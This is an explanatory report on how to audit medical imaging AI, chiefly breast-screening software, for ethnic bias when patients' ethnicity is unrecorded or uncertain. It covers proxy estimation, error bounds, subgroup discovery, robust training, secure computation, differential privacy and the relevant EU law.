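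As long as the assumption holds and the labels are better than chance, labelling errors can only shrink the measured gap. A clear gap between estimated groups is therefore evidence of a real gap at least as large, but a small gap is only weak evidence of fairness. An auditor who knows qA and qB can divide the measured gap by 0.57 to recover the real gap of 15 points, but the uncertainty grows by the same factor. With 2,000 cancers labelled A and 100 labelled B, the measured gap has a 95% interval of about 0 to 17 points, and the corrected gap has one of about 0 to 30 points.

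The auditor also has to measure qA and qB among women with cancer, and qB depends heavily on the size of the minority. In the screening programme, 285 of the women with cancer are in the majority and 15 are in the minority. Suppose a predictor correctly identifies 90% of minority women and wrongly labels 5% of the others as minority, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.98 allows. It would label about 28 women with cancer as minority, about half of them wrongly, and a 15-point gap between the groups would appear to be about 7 points.

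*Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (Awasthi and Beutel, 2021) reports experiments in which a more accurate predictor was not always better for an audit. It also shows that concentrating the errors in one group can help. The formula shows why. Suppose groups A and B each contain 50 women and the predictor mislabels 10 of the 100. If it mislabels five from each group, 90% of the women in each predicted group belong there, and the measured gap is 80% of the true gap. If it mislabels ten from B and none from A, the shares are 83% for A and 100% for B, and the measured gap is 83% of the true gap.

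### When the errors depend on detection

The assumption is doubtful when the predictor and the diagnostic software use the same image, since a poor image can mislead both. The table shows what can happen with 2,100 cancers, 1,980 in the majority and 120 in the minority. In every row, the true sensitivities are 85% and 70%, qA is 0.97 and qB is 0.60.

| Labelling errors | Measured in "majority" | Measured in "minority" | Apparent gap |
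|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to detection | 84.6% | 76% | 8.6 points |
| More common for majority women whose cancers the software missed | 85.5% | 58% | 27 points |
| More common for minority women whose cancers the software missed | 84.0% | 88% | 4 points in the minority's favour |

In the middle row, the predictor has learned to associate an old type of machine with the minority. It wrongly labels 40 majority women X-rayed on that machine as minority, and the software finds only 16 of their cancers because the images are poor. In the bottom row, the predictor correctly labels minority women mainly when their images are sharp. The software finds 54 of the 60 cancers in the minority women the predictor labels correctly, but only 30 of the 60 in those it labels as majority.

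Kallus and colleagues cite two studies in which estimated race tended to overstate the true disparity in American mortgage data, which include applicants' self-reported race. A model that appears unbiased across estimated groups may also still be biased across the real ones. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) gives examples in which a model's output is unrelated to the predicted group but still related to the true one, even though the group prediction is the best that the data allow.

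### Bounds in place of an estimate

Kallus and colleagues asked what an auditor can conclude without any assumption about the errors. The auditor has one dataset with proxies and outcomes, and another with proxies and group membership, but cannot match people across the two. Unless the proxies perfectly predict either group membership or outcomes, the data are consistent with many different gaps between groups. Adding more records of the same kind doesn't show which gap is the real one, but the auditor can calculate the smallest and largest possible gaps.

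Suppose 100 women have cancer, 20 of them from a minority, and the software misses 15 of the 100 cancers. With no proxy, the minority could account for none of the missed cancers or all 15, so the gap could be anything from 19 points in its favour to 75 points against it. Now add the district where each woman lives:

| District | Women with cancer | From the minority | Missed | Missed in the minority |
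|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 20 | 18 | 5 | 3 to 5 |
| West | 80 | 2 | 10 | 0 to 2 |

In the East, only two women belong to the majority, so at least three of the five missed cancers must be in minority women. Across both districts, the software missed between 3 and 7 of the minority's 20 cancers. The gap is therefore between 0 and 25 points. This simplified case assumes that the auditor knows how many women *with cancer* in each district belong to the minority. If the auditor knew only the minority's share of the whole population, the range would be wider.

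An auditor could get a single figure, 11 points, by assuming that detection is unrelated to ethnicity within each district. But the audit is meant, in part, to find out whether the software treats neighbours from different groups alike. Kallus and colleagues consider such assumptions too unrealistic for most proxies.

They tested their method on 14,903 American mortgage applications, using county and income as proxies for race. The bounds contained the true differences in approval rates but were always too wide to rule out equal rates. In a second test, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic proxies for race gave much narrower bounds. Few screening programmes have genetic data, and it would be odd to collect it just to avoid asking people their race.

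In *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2022) derived bounds on the gap in a model's performance between groups when the missing attribute is predicted with a known error rate. They predicted sex on CheXpert with 2.3% error. Without using the patients' recorded sex in the audit, they could guarantee that the sensitivity gap between the sexes was at most about 10 percentage points, or 6 after they adjusted the model.

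The method would be hard to use for a small minority and a rare disease. The number of people wrongly assigned to a group must be no more than half the number of people assigned to it who have the disease. In the screening programme, that allows about seven wrong assignments to the minority among 50,000 women. If the auditor can measure the predictor's errors only among women with cancer, the limit is about seven in 300, which is strict but conceivable.

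The 2025 paper by Bharti and colleagues extends the approach to calibration, meaning whether predicted risks match how often patients are ill. For two CheXpert models, it certifies an error of at most 0.11 or 0.12 in every group. But the measure weights each group's error by the group's size. Black patients make up about 6% of the total, so their weighted error could never exceed about 0.06, and the guarantee adds nothing for them.

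### Wrong entries in hospital records

Recorded ethnicity can be wrong too. A receptionist may guess it from a patient's appearance, use "other" to save time, or copy an entry made before the categories changed. The same formula applies to these errors, with the patient's own answer as the true label.

Recording errors again distort results most for a small minority. Suppose a hospital records all 15 minority women with cancer correctly, but wrongly records 6 of the 285 majority women as belonging to the minority. Only 2% of the majority entries are wrong, but they account for 6 of the 21 women recorded as minority. A true gap of 15 points between the groups would appear as less than 11.

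Errors in records can also depend on whether the programme detected the cancer. If staff correct a woman's entry when she comes in for treatment, the records will be more accurate for women whose cancers the programme found than for women whose cancers it missed and who were diagnosed elsewhere. An auditor can check this by asking a sample of women how they describe themselves and comparing their answers with the records. The auditor should include women from both groups and measure accuracy separately for each, because an overall figure would not show the difference.

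### Is an estimated ethnicity special category data?

An estimated ethnicity will often count as special category data under Article 9 of the GDPR. After the Court of Justice's ruling in C-184/20, an auditor who assigns each patient an ethnicity from her surname should make sure an Article 9 exception applies, just as if the hospital had asked the patient for her ethnicity, even if some of the labels are wrong. Figures for whole districts, as in the bounds example, are easier to defend because nobody assigns an ethnicity to any individual.

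A company can use the Article 4a exception only if other data, including proxies, would not be effective. An authority might ask why the company wants recorded ethnicity when it could use postcodes, and the company would have a good answer in the error calculations above.

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act has also prohibited systems that categorise individual people based on their biometric data to infer their race, religion, sexual orientation or certain other characteristics. The list does not include sex or age. The ban does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as images. Adding estimated race to a hospital's old mammograms for an audit fits this exemption well if the hospital obtained and shared the images lawfully. The exemption applies only to the AI Act's ban, so the auditor still needs an exception under the GDPR.

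Using software to predict each new patient's race and choose a cut-off for her accordingly would be different, because the software would be categorising a person during her care. Whether the ban applies would depend on whether her scan is biometric data.

### Are medical scans biometric data?

The GDPR defines biometric data as data that results from specific technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allows or confirms their unique identification. Under its recitals, a photograph counts as biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that allow such identification. By analogy, a mammogram that a hospital stores for diagnosis is health data but not biometric data. It would become biometric data if someone used software to match it to a particular woman.

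The AI Act's definition is similar but leaves out unique identification. Read alone, it could cover any scan, since a scan is a technical record of the body. However, a recital says the term should be interpreted in light of the GDPR's definition, which suggests the narrower meaning applies. That meaning is less reassuring given the experiments that matched chest X-rays from the same patient, because they show that a scan can identify someone even if nobody intends it to.

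No court has decided the question, but an auditor can largely avoid it by labelling only existing datasets. Article 5(1)(g) does not apply to estimates from names or postcodes, because these estimates do not involve biometric data on either reading.

### Objections to assigning race by machine

Banerjee and colleagues define racial identity as a social, political and legal construct that depends on how people see themselves and how others see them, neither of which a scan records. A model that outputs "Black" is matching a scan to a statistical pattern among patients who gave that answer on an American form. Presenting its output as the patient's race encourages the belief that race is a biological fact that a machine can detect.

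Estimation also takes away patients' control over whether to disclose an attribute. A hospital could estimate a woman's ethnicity after she declined to state it, which would make her refusal meaningless. A program that can sort a hospital archive by race would also work just as well for someone with worse intentions. In countries where officials once used registers of Jews or Roma to persecute them, people have good reason to object to such a program, even if an auditor is the first to use it.

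Bharti, Yi and Sulam acknowledge that predicting sensitive attributes is controversial, but argue that refusing to do it also has drawbacks. Diagnostic models can pick up the same attributes indirectly and base their decisions on them, and ignoring the attributes does not prevent this. Banerjee and colleagues warn that if a model used race to misdiagnose Black patients, radiologists looking at the same images could not tell.

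These arguments make a stronger case for estimating group totals than for labelling individuals. They are weakest where the hospital could ask patients, since self-reported answers are more accurate and leave the choice with the patient. For old scans, where the hospital can no longer ask, an auditor could leave out anyone who declined to answer, delete the estimated labels after the calculation, and publish the results as based on predictions, with their error rates.

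## What can be tested when no group labels exist?

Without group labels, an auditor can still find kinds of images on which the software performs badly. But they usually can't tell whether those images come disproportionately from an ethnic minority, and they can't rule out a performance gap between ethnic groups. Hospital D would be in this position if it decided against estimating its patients' ethnicity from a proxy, though it would still have the mammograms, the diagnoses and whatever else its staff recorded.

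### Testing by recorded variables

Testers usually fall back on comparing error rates by age, breast density, scanner, hospital and type of cancer. This directly reveals any difference in error rates between age groups. The other variables matter mainly because they affect how hard a cancer is to see.

Goldring and colleagues also recommend testing by the thickness of the compressed breast, which was recorded for every woman in their British sample. Thicker breasts need higher-energy X-rays, which reduce the contrast between tissues, and longer exposures, during which movement can blur the image. Deprivation is correlated with obesity, and obesity with breast size, so software that does badly on thick breasts may miss a larger share of cancers in poorer areas.

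Auditors should check recorded variables before relying on them. In the same sample, 7,134 images showed an implant or another medical device, but the header marked an implant in only 41% of them. Some of the remaining images may have shown pacemakers, but an auditor who relied on the header could still miss many women with implants.

A recorded variable reveals an ethnic gap only if the variable and ethnicity are related. Suppose the software finds 90% of cancers in less dense breasts and 75% in dense ones. The auditor knows from published surveys that 60% of minority women with cancer have dense breasts, compared with 40% of majority women. The expected sensitivities are:

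- minority: 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 75% = 81%
- majority: 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 75% = 84%

Differences in density would therefore produce a gap of 3 points. But this calculation assumes that the software works equally well for both groups at the same density, which nobody has tested. If it finds 20 percentage points fewer of the minority's cancers at each density, the real gap is 23 points. Because the minority has only 5% of the cancers, the additional missed cancers would lower overall sensitivity by about 1.5 points in dense breasts and 0.7 points in less dense ones, which an auditor would not notice.

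Comparing hospitals is more informative if the minority is concentrated in one of them. If minority women make up 40% of the cancer patients at one hospital and 2% at another, a true gap of 20 points between the groups would produce a 7.6-point difference between the hospitals. However, a difference between the hospitals' machines could produce the same result.

### How software finds groups in images

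Ferrante and Echeveste argue that audits should look beyond standard demographic attributes, because software can also learn misleading shortcuts from things such as hospital tubes or scanner settings. Hospitals do not record all of these, so some researchers search for them in the images. The method, called subgroup discovery, has four steps:

1. A network that has already learned from many other images turns each scan into a list of numbers, so that scans that look alike get similar lists.
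2. A clustering program sorts the scans into groups with similar lists. Some versions also use the diagnostic model's predictions.
3. The auditor calculates the diagnostic model's error rates in each cluster and compares them with its error rates on the remaining scans.
4. A clinician inspects scans from the worst clusters and tries to identify what they have in common.

The method can find conspicuous patterns. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, added artificial bright lines and hospital tags to chest X-rays, mostly those of patients with an enlarged heart. A diagnostic model learned to rely on these marks. The clustering program had no information about the marks, but it still found groups that showed the resulting differences in the model's accuracy.

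In a further test on unaltered skin images, one cluster contained 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions, and the model classified only 5% of these 738 lesions correctly. The clusters matched visual features such as lesion colour and size much better than they matched the patient's sex.

### Do the clusters match demographic groups?

The clusters sometimes match patients' sex well, but they match age less well and race very poorly. Queiroz, Anjos and Berton (2024), in *Using Backbone Foundation Model for Evaluating Fairness in Chest Radiography*, clustered 58,662 X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection and 30,802 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), one per patient. They got 15 clusters from CheXpert, with about a quarter of its images left unclustered, and 22 from the NIH collection.

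In CheXpert, women made up 2.2% of one cluster and 97.9% of another, although the two had similar age profiles. Other clusters had equal numbers of women and men. Age was harder to recover from the clusters. In the second collection, only children under about 15 formed a clearly separate group, and no cluster represented patients over 70.

Queiroz and colleagues also drew the same number of images from each cluster to see whether this would balance the sexes. In CheXpert, the difference between the shares of men and women fell from 9.16 percentage points in a random sample to 4.72 in the cluster sample. In the other collection, it fell from 6.4 to 0.24. The researchers did not compare error rates between clusters, so these figures do not show that a diagnostic model became fairer.

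A larger study did make that comparison. For *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect an enlarged heart, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays from Stanford. The model's sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across 15 clusters of test images, and from 39% to 60% across groups defined by recorded information, such as sex, age, race and X-ray view.

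The clusters mostly followed the X-ray view and the presence of medical devices. Pacific Islander was the only racial or ethnic category associated with any cluster. Yet the recorded data showed that the model's sensitivity for Black patients was 13 points above average and its specificity 5 points below. An auditor who had only the clusters would have found large problems but probably missed this difference.

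A few labels can make the clusters more useful. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained software to estimate recorded attributes from an image, then used a small labelled set to correct its confidence in those estimates. They checked how well the resulting groups matched the attribute most closely tied to the diagnostic model's failures. On retinal images this was age, and the groups matched it for 83% of images, compared with 38% for clusters based on images alone. On skin images the figures were 82% and 29%. On chest X-rays the new method did no better, with 71% compared with 72%. None of these tests involved ethnicity.

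### Gaps that arise by construction or by chance

Sensitivity varied widely between clusters in the 2026 study, partly because of how the researchers made the clusters. They gave the clustering program the diagnostic model's predictions as well as the images. One cluster, made up largely of X-rays that the model had classified as positive, had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 2%. Any group selected for positive predictions will have high sensitivity and low specificity. That cluster was also the only one whose AUC, which does not depend on a single cut-off, differed significantly from that of the remaining images.

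Chance is a bigger problem in screening, where there are few cancers. If Hospital D sorts its 300 cancers into 15 equal clusters, each will contain 20. Even if the software's true sensitivity is 85% in every cluster, there is about a 65% chance that it will find 70% or fewer of the cancers in at least one cluster.

The auditor should therefore define the clusters on one set of images and measure error rates on another, as Bissoto and colleagues did. They also used a stricter significance threshold to allow for the number of comparisons. Even then, they could not explain every difference. For example, two clusters with similar recorded characteristics differed by 24 points in sensitivity.

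### Training for the worst-off group

Other methods try to protect unknown groups during training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss across all images, where the loss measures how wrong the model is on each one. A small group contributes little to this average, so a model can do well overall while doing badly for that group.

Distributionally robust optimisation instead minimises the loss for the worst-off group above a chosen size. In the simplest version, a developer who wants to protect every group that makes up at least 5% of patients trains the model on the 5% of images with the highest loss, which change as the model learns. If the model does well on the worst 5%, it must do at least as well on average for every group of that size or larger in the training data.

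*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) used a smoother version, which ignores examples with a loss below a threshold and gives more weight to those further above it. The paper tested this version on software that suggests the next word in a tweet. Among users typing tweets in African-American English, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to keep using the software rose from 70% to 85%.

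*Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) proposes adversarial reweighting, which uses two models. One learns the main task. The other, the adversary, looks for patterns in the cases that the first model gets wrong and gives those cases more weight. The first model then improves on them, and the process repeats. The adversary is deliberately simple, so it is better at finding clusters of errors than isolated ones. On X-rays, it might give more weight to images from an old machine, but it would have difficulty singling out one mislabelled image.

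Lahoti and colleagues tested the method on tabular data about income, law school admission and reoffending, and it improved the AUC for the worst-off demographic groups. They needed the real group labels to show this improvement. The method depends on the recorded data containing some information about group membership.

Clusters can also replace demographic groups in training. In *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained models on skin images and mammograms to reduce differences between clusters of similar-looking images. With their best method, the average AUC gap between demographic groups was 0.067 when they trained with clusters and 0.082 when they trained with real demographic labels. With another method, using clusters widened the gap from 0.095 to 0.106. For mammograms, they could compare only women aged 55 or under with older women.

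They also prove that a demographic group's average loss cannot exceed that of the worst cluster if the group is made up of whole clusters. Their own skin data do not meet this condition, because every cluster contained both sexes, with men making up between 39% and 70%. The smaller gaps are encouraging experimental results, but the proof does not guarantee them.

### A bound that proves nothing for a small minority

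An auditor might hope to use the same reasoning to limit how badly a finished model can perform for an unknown group. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, give the exact limit for software that answers yes or no. If the overall error rate is e and a group makes up a share α of the cases, then:

error rate in the group ≤ min(1, e/α)

The limit assumes that as many of the errors as possible fall on the group. In the screening programme, the minority has 15 of the 300 cancers, or 5%. If the software misses 60 cancers, or 20%, all 15 could be among them. The formula gives 0.20/0.05 = 4, which is capped at 100%, so the test can't rule out any miss rate for the minority.

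| Overall miss rate | Group's share of cancers | Highest possible miss rate in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 20% | 5% | 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 100% |
| 1% | 5% | 20% |

The overall miss rate can limit the possible miss rate in a group with 5% of the cancers only if the software misses fewer than 5% of cancers overall. Even with AI support, screening in the Swedish MASAI trial missed about 20%. This kind of limit is more useful for false alarms, which are much rarer. If a programme wrongly recalls 1.5% of healthy women, as both arms of that trial did, the rate in a group that makes up 5% of healthy women can be at most 30%, which is still far too high to be reassuring.

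This bound depends only on the overall error rate, so the model with the fewest errors has the best bound, and worst-case training can't improve it beyond what ordinary training can achieve. Worst-case training can still change a model, because training uses a graded loss instead of counting right and wrong answers, but an auditor can't use the bound to prove that a small minority benefited.

Zhai and colleagues got around this by choosing at random between several models. Suppose five models are each right 90% of the time, and at least four of the five are right about every patient. If the software picks one of the five at random for each patient, no patient's chance of an error exceeds 20%, so no group's expected error rate does either. This spreads the errors more evenly, but the average error rate is still 10%. A hospital would also have to explain why a woman's result could depend on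 a random draw.

### Hard cases or social groups?

The main objection to worst-case methods is that the "group" they protect may have nothing in common except the model's errors. Wang and colleagues note that it may consist mostly of misclassified cases, so improving results for it may not help disadvantaged communities. In breast screening, the cases with the highest loss could be very small tumours, which are hard to see in anyone.

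They could also be images with wrong labels. *DORO* (2021), which proposes a more stable version of robust optimisation, traces the original method's erratic performance to outliers, meaning unusual or wrongly labelled cases. In an experiment on reoffending data, results were good and stable once the researchers removed the outliers. Lahoti and colleagues' method also became less accurate when labels were wrong.

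Wrong labels could cause these methods to harm the people they are meant to protect. If doctors have wrongly recorded women from a minority as healthy more often than other women, a model that flags their cancers appears to be making serious mistakes. A worst-case method gives these images extra weight and so teaches the model to miss the same cancers. Before using such a method, a developer should have radiologists check the images with the highest loss.

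The reply to the objection is that patients deserve protection even if their group has no name. In the 2026 chest X-ray study, the model found only 10% of enlarged hearts in a cluster associated with heavier men. Doctors should know this, whether or not the law protects heavy men as a group. Averages for named groups can also be misleading. Tian, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *DuetMoE* that two groups can have similar averages even when the model serves some patients in each group poorly.

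This is a convincing reason to look for unnamed groups, but doing so does not show whether a model performs equally well across ethnic groups. A model can improve for the cluster where it performs worst while a gap between ethnic groups stays the same or widens. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the groups their method protects may differ from those that have suffered historical discrimination. They consider the method unsuitable for high-stakes fairness decisions such as loans or university admissions.

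### What a provider could claim in its technical documentation

These tests could help a provider show that it has examined its product for possible bias, as Article 10 of the AI Act will require. How much they help depends on what the provider claims.

| Claim | Do tests without group labels support it? |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity in dense breasts is 75%, with a stated interval | Yes, if there are enough cancers |
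| The software performs poorly on images with implants | Yes, if the result holds on new images |
| Density differences would produce an ethnic gap of about 3 points | Only as an estimate of one cause |
| Robust training reduced ethnic bias | No, because this needs ethnicity labels |
| Sensitivity is similar in all ethnic groups | No |

The documentation should describe how the provider chose the clusters, how many it compared, how many cancers each contained, and what the clinicians found. It should include clusters that nobody could explain. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients in a cluster where the software performs poorly to a specialist and monitoring its results for them separately, which a hospital can do without knowing the cause. Goldring and colleagues recommend clearly defining the subcategories for which a model is valid. If the provider has no evidence by ethnicity,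 it should state that in the instructions for use.

A small labelled sample would make this evidence much stronger. Li and colleagues found that, on retinal images, labelling 2% to 5% of the data was enough to get most of the benefit of their method. A provider could ask a hospital for the ethnicity of a few hundred women, some from the worst clusters and some from the rest. This could show whether the minority is over-represented among the images on which the software fails, though the sample would be too small to measure a gap in sensitivity.

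## How can sensitive attributes be used in an audit without being released?

To compare sensitivity between two groups, an auditor needs only the number of cancers found and missed in each. A hospital that records ethnicity can count these itself and share the totals without releasing patient records. But totals for a small group can reveal information about an individual patient, and withholding them can exclude that group from the audit.

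### Five ways to keep control of the attributes

Suppose a company sells software that finds cancer on mammograms, and hospitals already use it. The table compares five ways to test it for ethnic bias.

| Arrangement | Images and predictions | Model | Ethnicity | What leaves | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consented audit set | Auditor | Auditor runs the company's copy | Auditor | Results by group | One breach exposes all the volunteers |
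| Trusted third party | Hospital | Hospital runs a copy | Third party | Coded predictions and diagnoses go to the third party, which returns totals | The third party may recognise patients |
| Evaluation inside each hospital | Hospital | Hospital runs a copy | Hospital | Counts by group | Small counts |
| Secure multi-party computation | Hospital | Hospital runs a copy | Hospital, or split between two organisations | Scrambled numbers, then totals | Small totals, or the inputs if the organisations collude |
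| Differential privacy | As in any row above | As above | As above | Totals with random noise | A limited amount about each patient, which grows with every release |

The simplest method is a consented audit set. Women agree to let an independent auditor use their mammograms and ethnicity data, and the auditor runs the software on the mammograms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology provides data and infrastructure for auditing face recognition in a similar way, as Wang and colleagues note. The main drawback is that the auditor has to recruit enough women from the minority who have had cancer. Volunteers may also differ from other patients. The auditor should limit how often a company can submit new versions, or the company could keep adjusting its software until it does well on that particular set.

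A third party is useful when it has an attribute that the hospital lacks. The keeper of a population register could match a hospital's coded list of found and missed cancers to country of birth and return only the totals. Wang and colleagues point out that voluntary data give accurate results only if response rates are high, that the main organisation can't check the third party's labels, and that data can leak from every additional organisation.

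Testing the AI inside each hospital exposes the least individual data. Ethnicity data never leaves the hospital, so the Article 4a ban on access by other parties is much less of an obstacle. The hospitals must first agree on the cut-off, the follow-up period and the ethnic categories, or their counts can't be added together. They should also check the output before releasing it, since an evaluation program written by the company could return more than counts.

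The cancer-imaging project INCISIVE built the infrastructure for this kind of audit. Tsave and colleagues report that each hospital kept its data in a local node while a central platform coordinated the processing. This shows that European hospitals can work together without pooling their images. But the project's fairness check did not include ethnicity, so the approach has not been tested there on the most difficult attribute.

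### Three hospitals and one small cell

Suppose hospitals P, Q and R record ethnicity in the same categories and return these counts:

| Hospital | Majority, found | Majority, missed | Minority, found | Minority, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 242 | 43 | 12 | 3 |
| Q | 221 | 39 | 30 | 10 |
| R | 253 | 45 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 716 | 127 | 43 | 14 |

The pooled sensitivity is 716 ÷ 843 = 84.9% for the majority and 43 ÷ 57 = 75.4% for the minority. The gap is 9.5 points, with a 95% interval of about 0 to 22 points. The hospitals should return counts rather than percentages. Averaging their three percentages for the minority (80%, 75% and 50%) would give 68%, because the two women at Hospital R would have as much weight as the 40 at Hospital Q.

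From the separate rows, the auditor can see that the software finds 85% of cancers in the majority group at every hospital, so a faulty machine at one of them is unlikely to explain the gap.

But Hospital R's row exposes two women. If one of them knows that the software found her cancer, she can work out that it missed the other woman's. If the software had missed both cancers, anyone who knew that a woman from the minority had been treated there for breast cancer would learn that the software had missed hers. In a small community, the row might also reveal that a second woman has cancer.

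Organisations that publish statistics often withhold counts below a threshold, such as five. A threshold of five would hide both of Hospital R's minority counts and Hospital P's three missed cancers. If Hospital P also published its total of 300 cancers, a reader could recover the hidden number by subtraction (300 − 242 − 43 − 12 = 3), so the hospital would have to hide a second count.

Suppression can also make the software look fairer than it is. The remaining counts for the minority add up to 42 found cancers and 10 missed ones, a sensitivity of 81%, which shrinks the gap from 9.5 points to about 4. Software usually misses fewer cancers than it finds, so a threshold tends to hide the misses. The auditor could avoid this error by excluding the minority women at P and R, but that would leave only 40 cancers from one hospital, with an interval of 60% to 86%.

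It is better to add the counts first and publish only the bottom row, where the smallest number is 14. The auditor could still inspect the separate rows in confidence. Publishing only the size of the gap would withhold too much. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) warns that a report can then show a gain in fairness that came from making the model worse for everyone.

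### Adding numbers that nobody sees

With secure multi-party computation, the hospitals can get the bottom row without showing anyone their own rows. Each hospital splits its count into two random-looking numbers, called shares, and sends them to two independent organisations. All sums run from 0 to 999 and then start again at 0, like a clock. The three hospitals could split the minority's missed cancers like this:

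| Hospital | True count | Share for organisation 1 | Share for organisation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 412 | 591 |
| Q | 10 | 745 | 265 |
| R | 1 | 88 | 913 |
| Sum | 14 | 245 | 769 |

Organisation 1 sees only 412, 745 and 88, and can learn nothing about the counts from them. Both organisations then publish their sums, and 245 + 769 = 1,014, which is 14 on this clock. The method hides the inputs, but people can still deduce information about them from the result. Hospital Q can subtract its own 10 missed cancers from the total and learn that the other two hospitals missed four between them. If Hospitals P and Q share their counts, they can calculate Hospital R's count exactly.

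The same method can keep a person's ethnicity separate from her test result. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) presents such a protocol for European recruitment software. A third party asks job applicants for their sensitive attributes, splits each answer into two shares, sends one share to the company and deletes the original. It also creates a dummy share for everyone who declines, so the company can't tell who answered. The protection works only if both organisations follow the protocol and don't collude.

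The team built a demonstrator at InfoJobs, a large European job platform. It processed 1,778,532 applications from 687,638 people in about 46 minutes, so computing time is unlikely to be a serious obstacle to periodic audits. But InfoJobs itself acted as the third party, and the only attributes were age and gender, which are not special category data. The demonstrator shows that the computation works at scale, but not that two separate organisations can run it together or that people would tell them their ethnicity.

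The protocol's timing of consent would not transfer well to cancer screening. He and colleagues ask for consent only after applicants know the outcome, so that nobody feels pressure to agree. In screening, asking that late could bias the audit, as in the earlier consent example. He and colleagues acknowledge that how the outcome affects people's willingness to share data is an open question in hiring too.

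LinkedIn already regularly uses a related system in the United States to compare its ranking software's results by race (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026, *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*). One team holds estimates of members' race and another holds the software's scores. The first team adds up encrypted scores that it can't read, and the second decrypts only the totals. LinkedIn also sets minimum group sizes. Only about 6% of its US members have reported their race, so the system relies heavily on estimates from surnames and addresses, which introduce errors. Both teams work for LinkedIn, so members still have to trust the company not to combine the data.

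Secure computation can't fill in missing data, and anyone who collects ethnicity for it still needs an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. If three hospitals already hold the data and trust one auditor, a confidential spreadsheet of counts would work nearly as well. The extra work of secure computation makes more sense when different organisations hold the ethnicity data and the test results, or when hospitals do not want anyone to see how they compare.

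### Noise on the published counts

Differential privacy limits what a published result can reveal about any one person. The publisher adds random noise, so that any given result is almost as likely with a particular patient's record as without it. The number ε (epsilon) sets the limit:

probability of a result with her record ≤ e^ε × probability without it

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. At ε = 0.1 the probabilities differ by a factor of at most 1.1, and at ε = 1 by at most 2.7. A smaller ε therefore gives more privacy but requires more noise. A standard method adds noise with a typical size of 1.4 ÷ ε to each count, regardless of the count's size. The table shows roughly how much error this adds to the sensitivities in the example.

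| Sensitivity | Cancers | Added error, ε = 1 | Added error, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, all hospitals | 843 | 0.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Minority, all hospitals | 57 | 2 points | 20 points |
| Minority, Hospital P only | 15 | 8 points | Too large to use |

At ε = 1, the noise hardly matters for the pooled minority figure, which already has a sampling error of almost 6 points. At ε = 0.1, the majority's figure is still usable but the minority's is not. If each hospital added its own noise before sending its counts, the error in the pooled minority figure at ε = 1 would rise from 2 points to about 3.4. Summing the counts securely and then adding noise once is therefore better.

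*From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) compares a group of 10,000 people with a group of 100 and gives the smaller group 10 times as much noise. With the method used here, the error in a rate would be 100 times larger for the smaller group, because it gets the same amount of noise as the larger group but is a hundredth of the size.

*Access Denied* (2025), a study of what data auditors need, cites research in which differential privacy did not greatly hinder audits as long as the sample was larger and the groups were equal in size. Ethnic groups in a screening programme are rarely equal in size. The study also describes a 2021 audit in which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined the tax authority's fraud-detection algorithm for childcare allowances. The Institute used only tables of right and wrong decisions by group, not individual records, and its analysis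 later served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

Noise can also be added to each person's answer before anyone uses it, as LinkedIn does with its self-reported data. With six categories and ε = 3, this method keeps the true answer 80% of the time and otherwise replaces it with one of the other five at random. If a minority makes up 5% of the population, only about half of the people given its label belong to it. The measured gap between groups is then smaller than the true gap and needs correcting, as it does with a poor proxy.

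Some developers instead add noise while training a model, to stop it from memorising patients' data. This protects the training data rather than the audit's results. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) warns that the noise can affect performance differently across groups. Suleymanov and Novruzova (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, likewise found that both the privacy benefit and the loss of performance were uneven. A model trained this way therefore still needs to be audited for differences between groups.

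### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space (EHDS) will give auditors a common route to hospital data. Under the 2025 regulation, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197* (2025), hospitals must make data from health records, medical devices and registries available for approved purposes. One of these is scientific research that includes "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", expressly including AI systems and medical devices. A company or a university could apply to audit mammography software on this basis. The main steps would be:

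1. The auditor sends one application to a national health data access body, even if the hospitals are in several countries. It must explain why anonymised data would not be enough if it wants pseudonymised data.
2. The body decides within three months and, if it approves, issues a data permit that names the people who may use the data.
3. The hospitals deliver the data within three months, and the body makes them available within another two.
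4. The auditor works in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system that logs what each user does. The body checks every download and lets out only non-personal data, such as totals.
5. The auditor publishes the results, normally within 18 months of finishing.

This could take eight months, or 14 if both the body and the hospitals use their extensions. The last step is valuable because it also applies to companies, which could otherwise withhold an unfavourable audit.

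An applicant that needs only totals can submit a simpler data request and receive statistics without seeing any records. This would suit an audit if the hospitals had already stored the software's predictions. The auditor would need a permit to run new software on old images.

Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. An opt-out doesn't affect permits that the body has already issued, and countries may make exceptions for some public-interest uses. Opt-outs can shrink an audit's sample or bias it in the same way that refused consent can.

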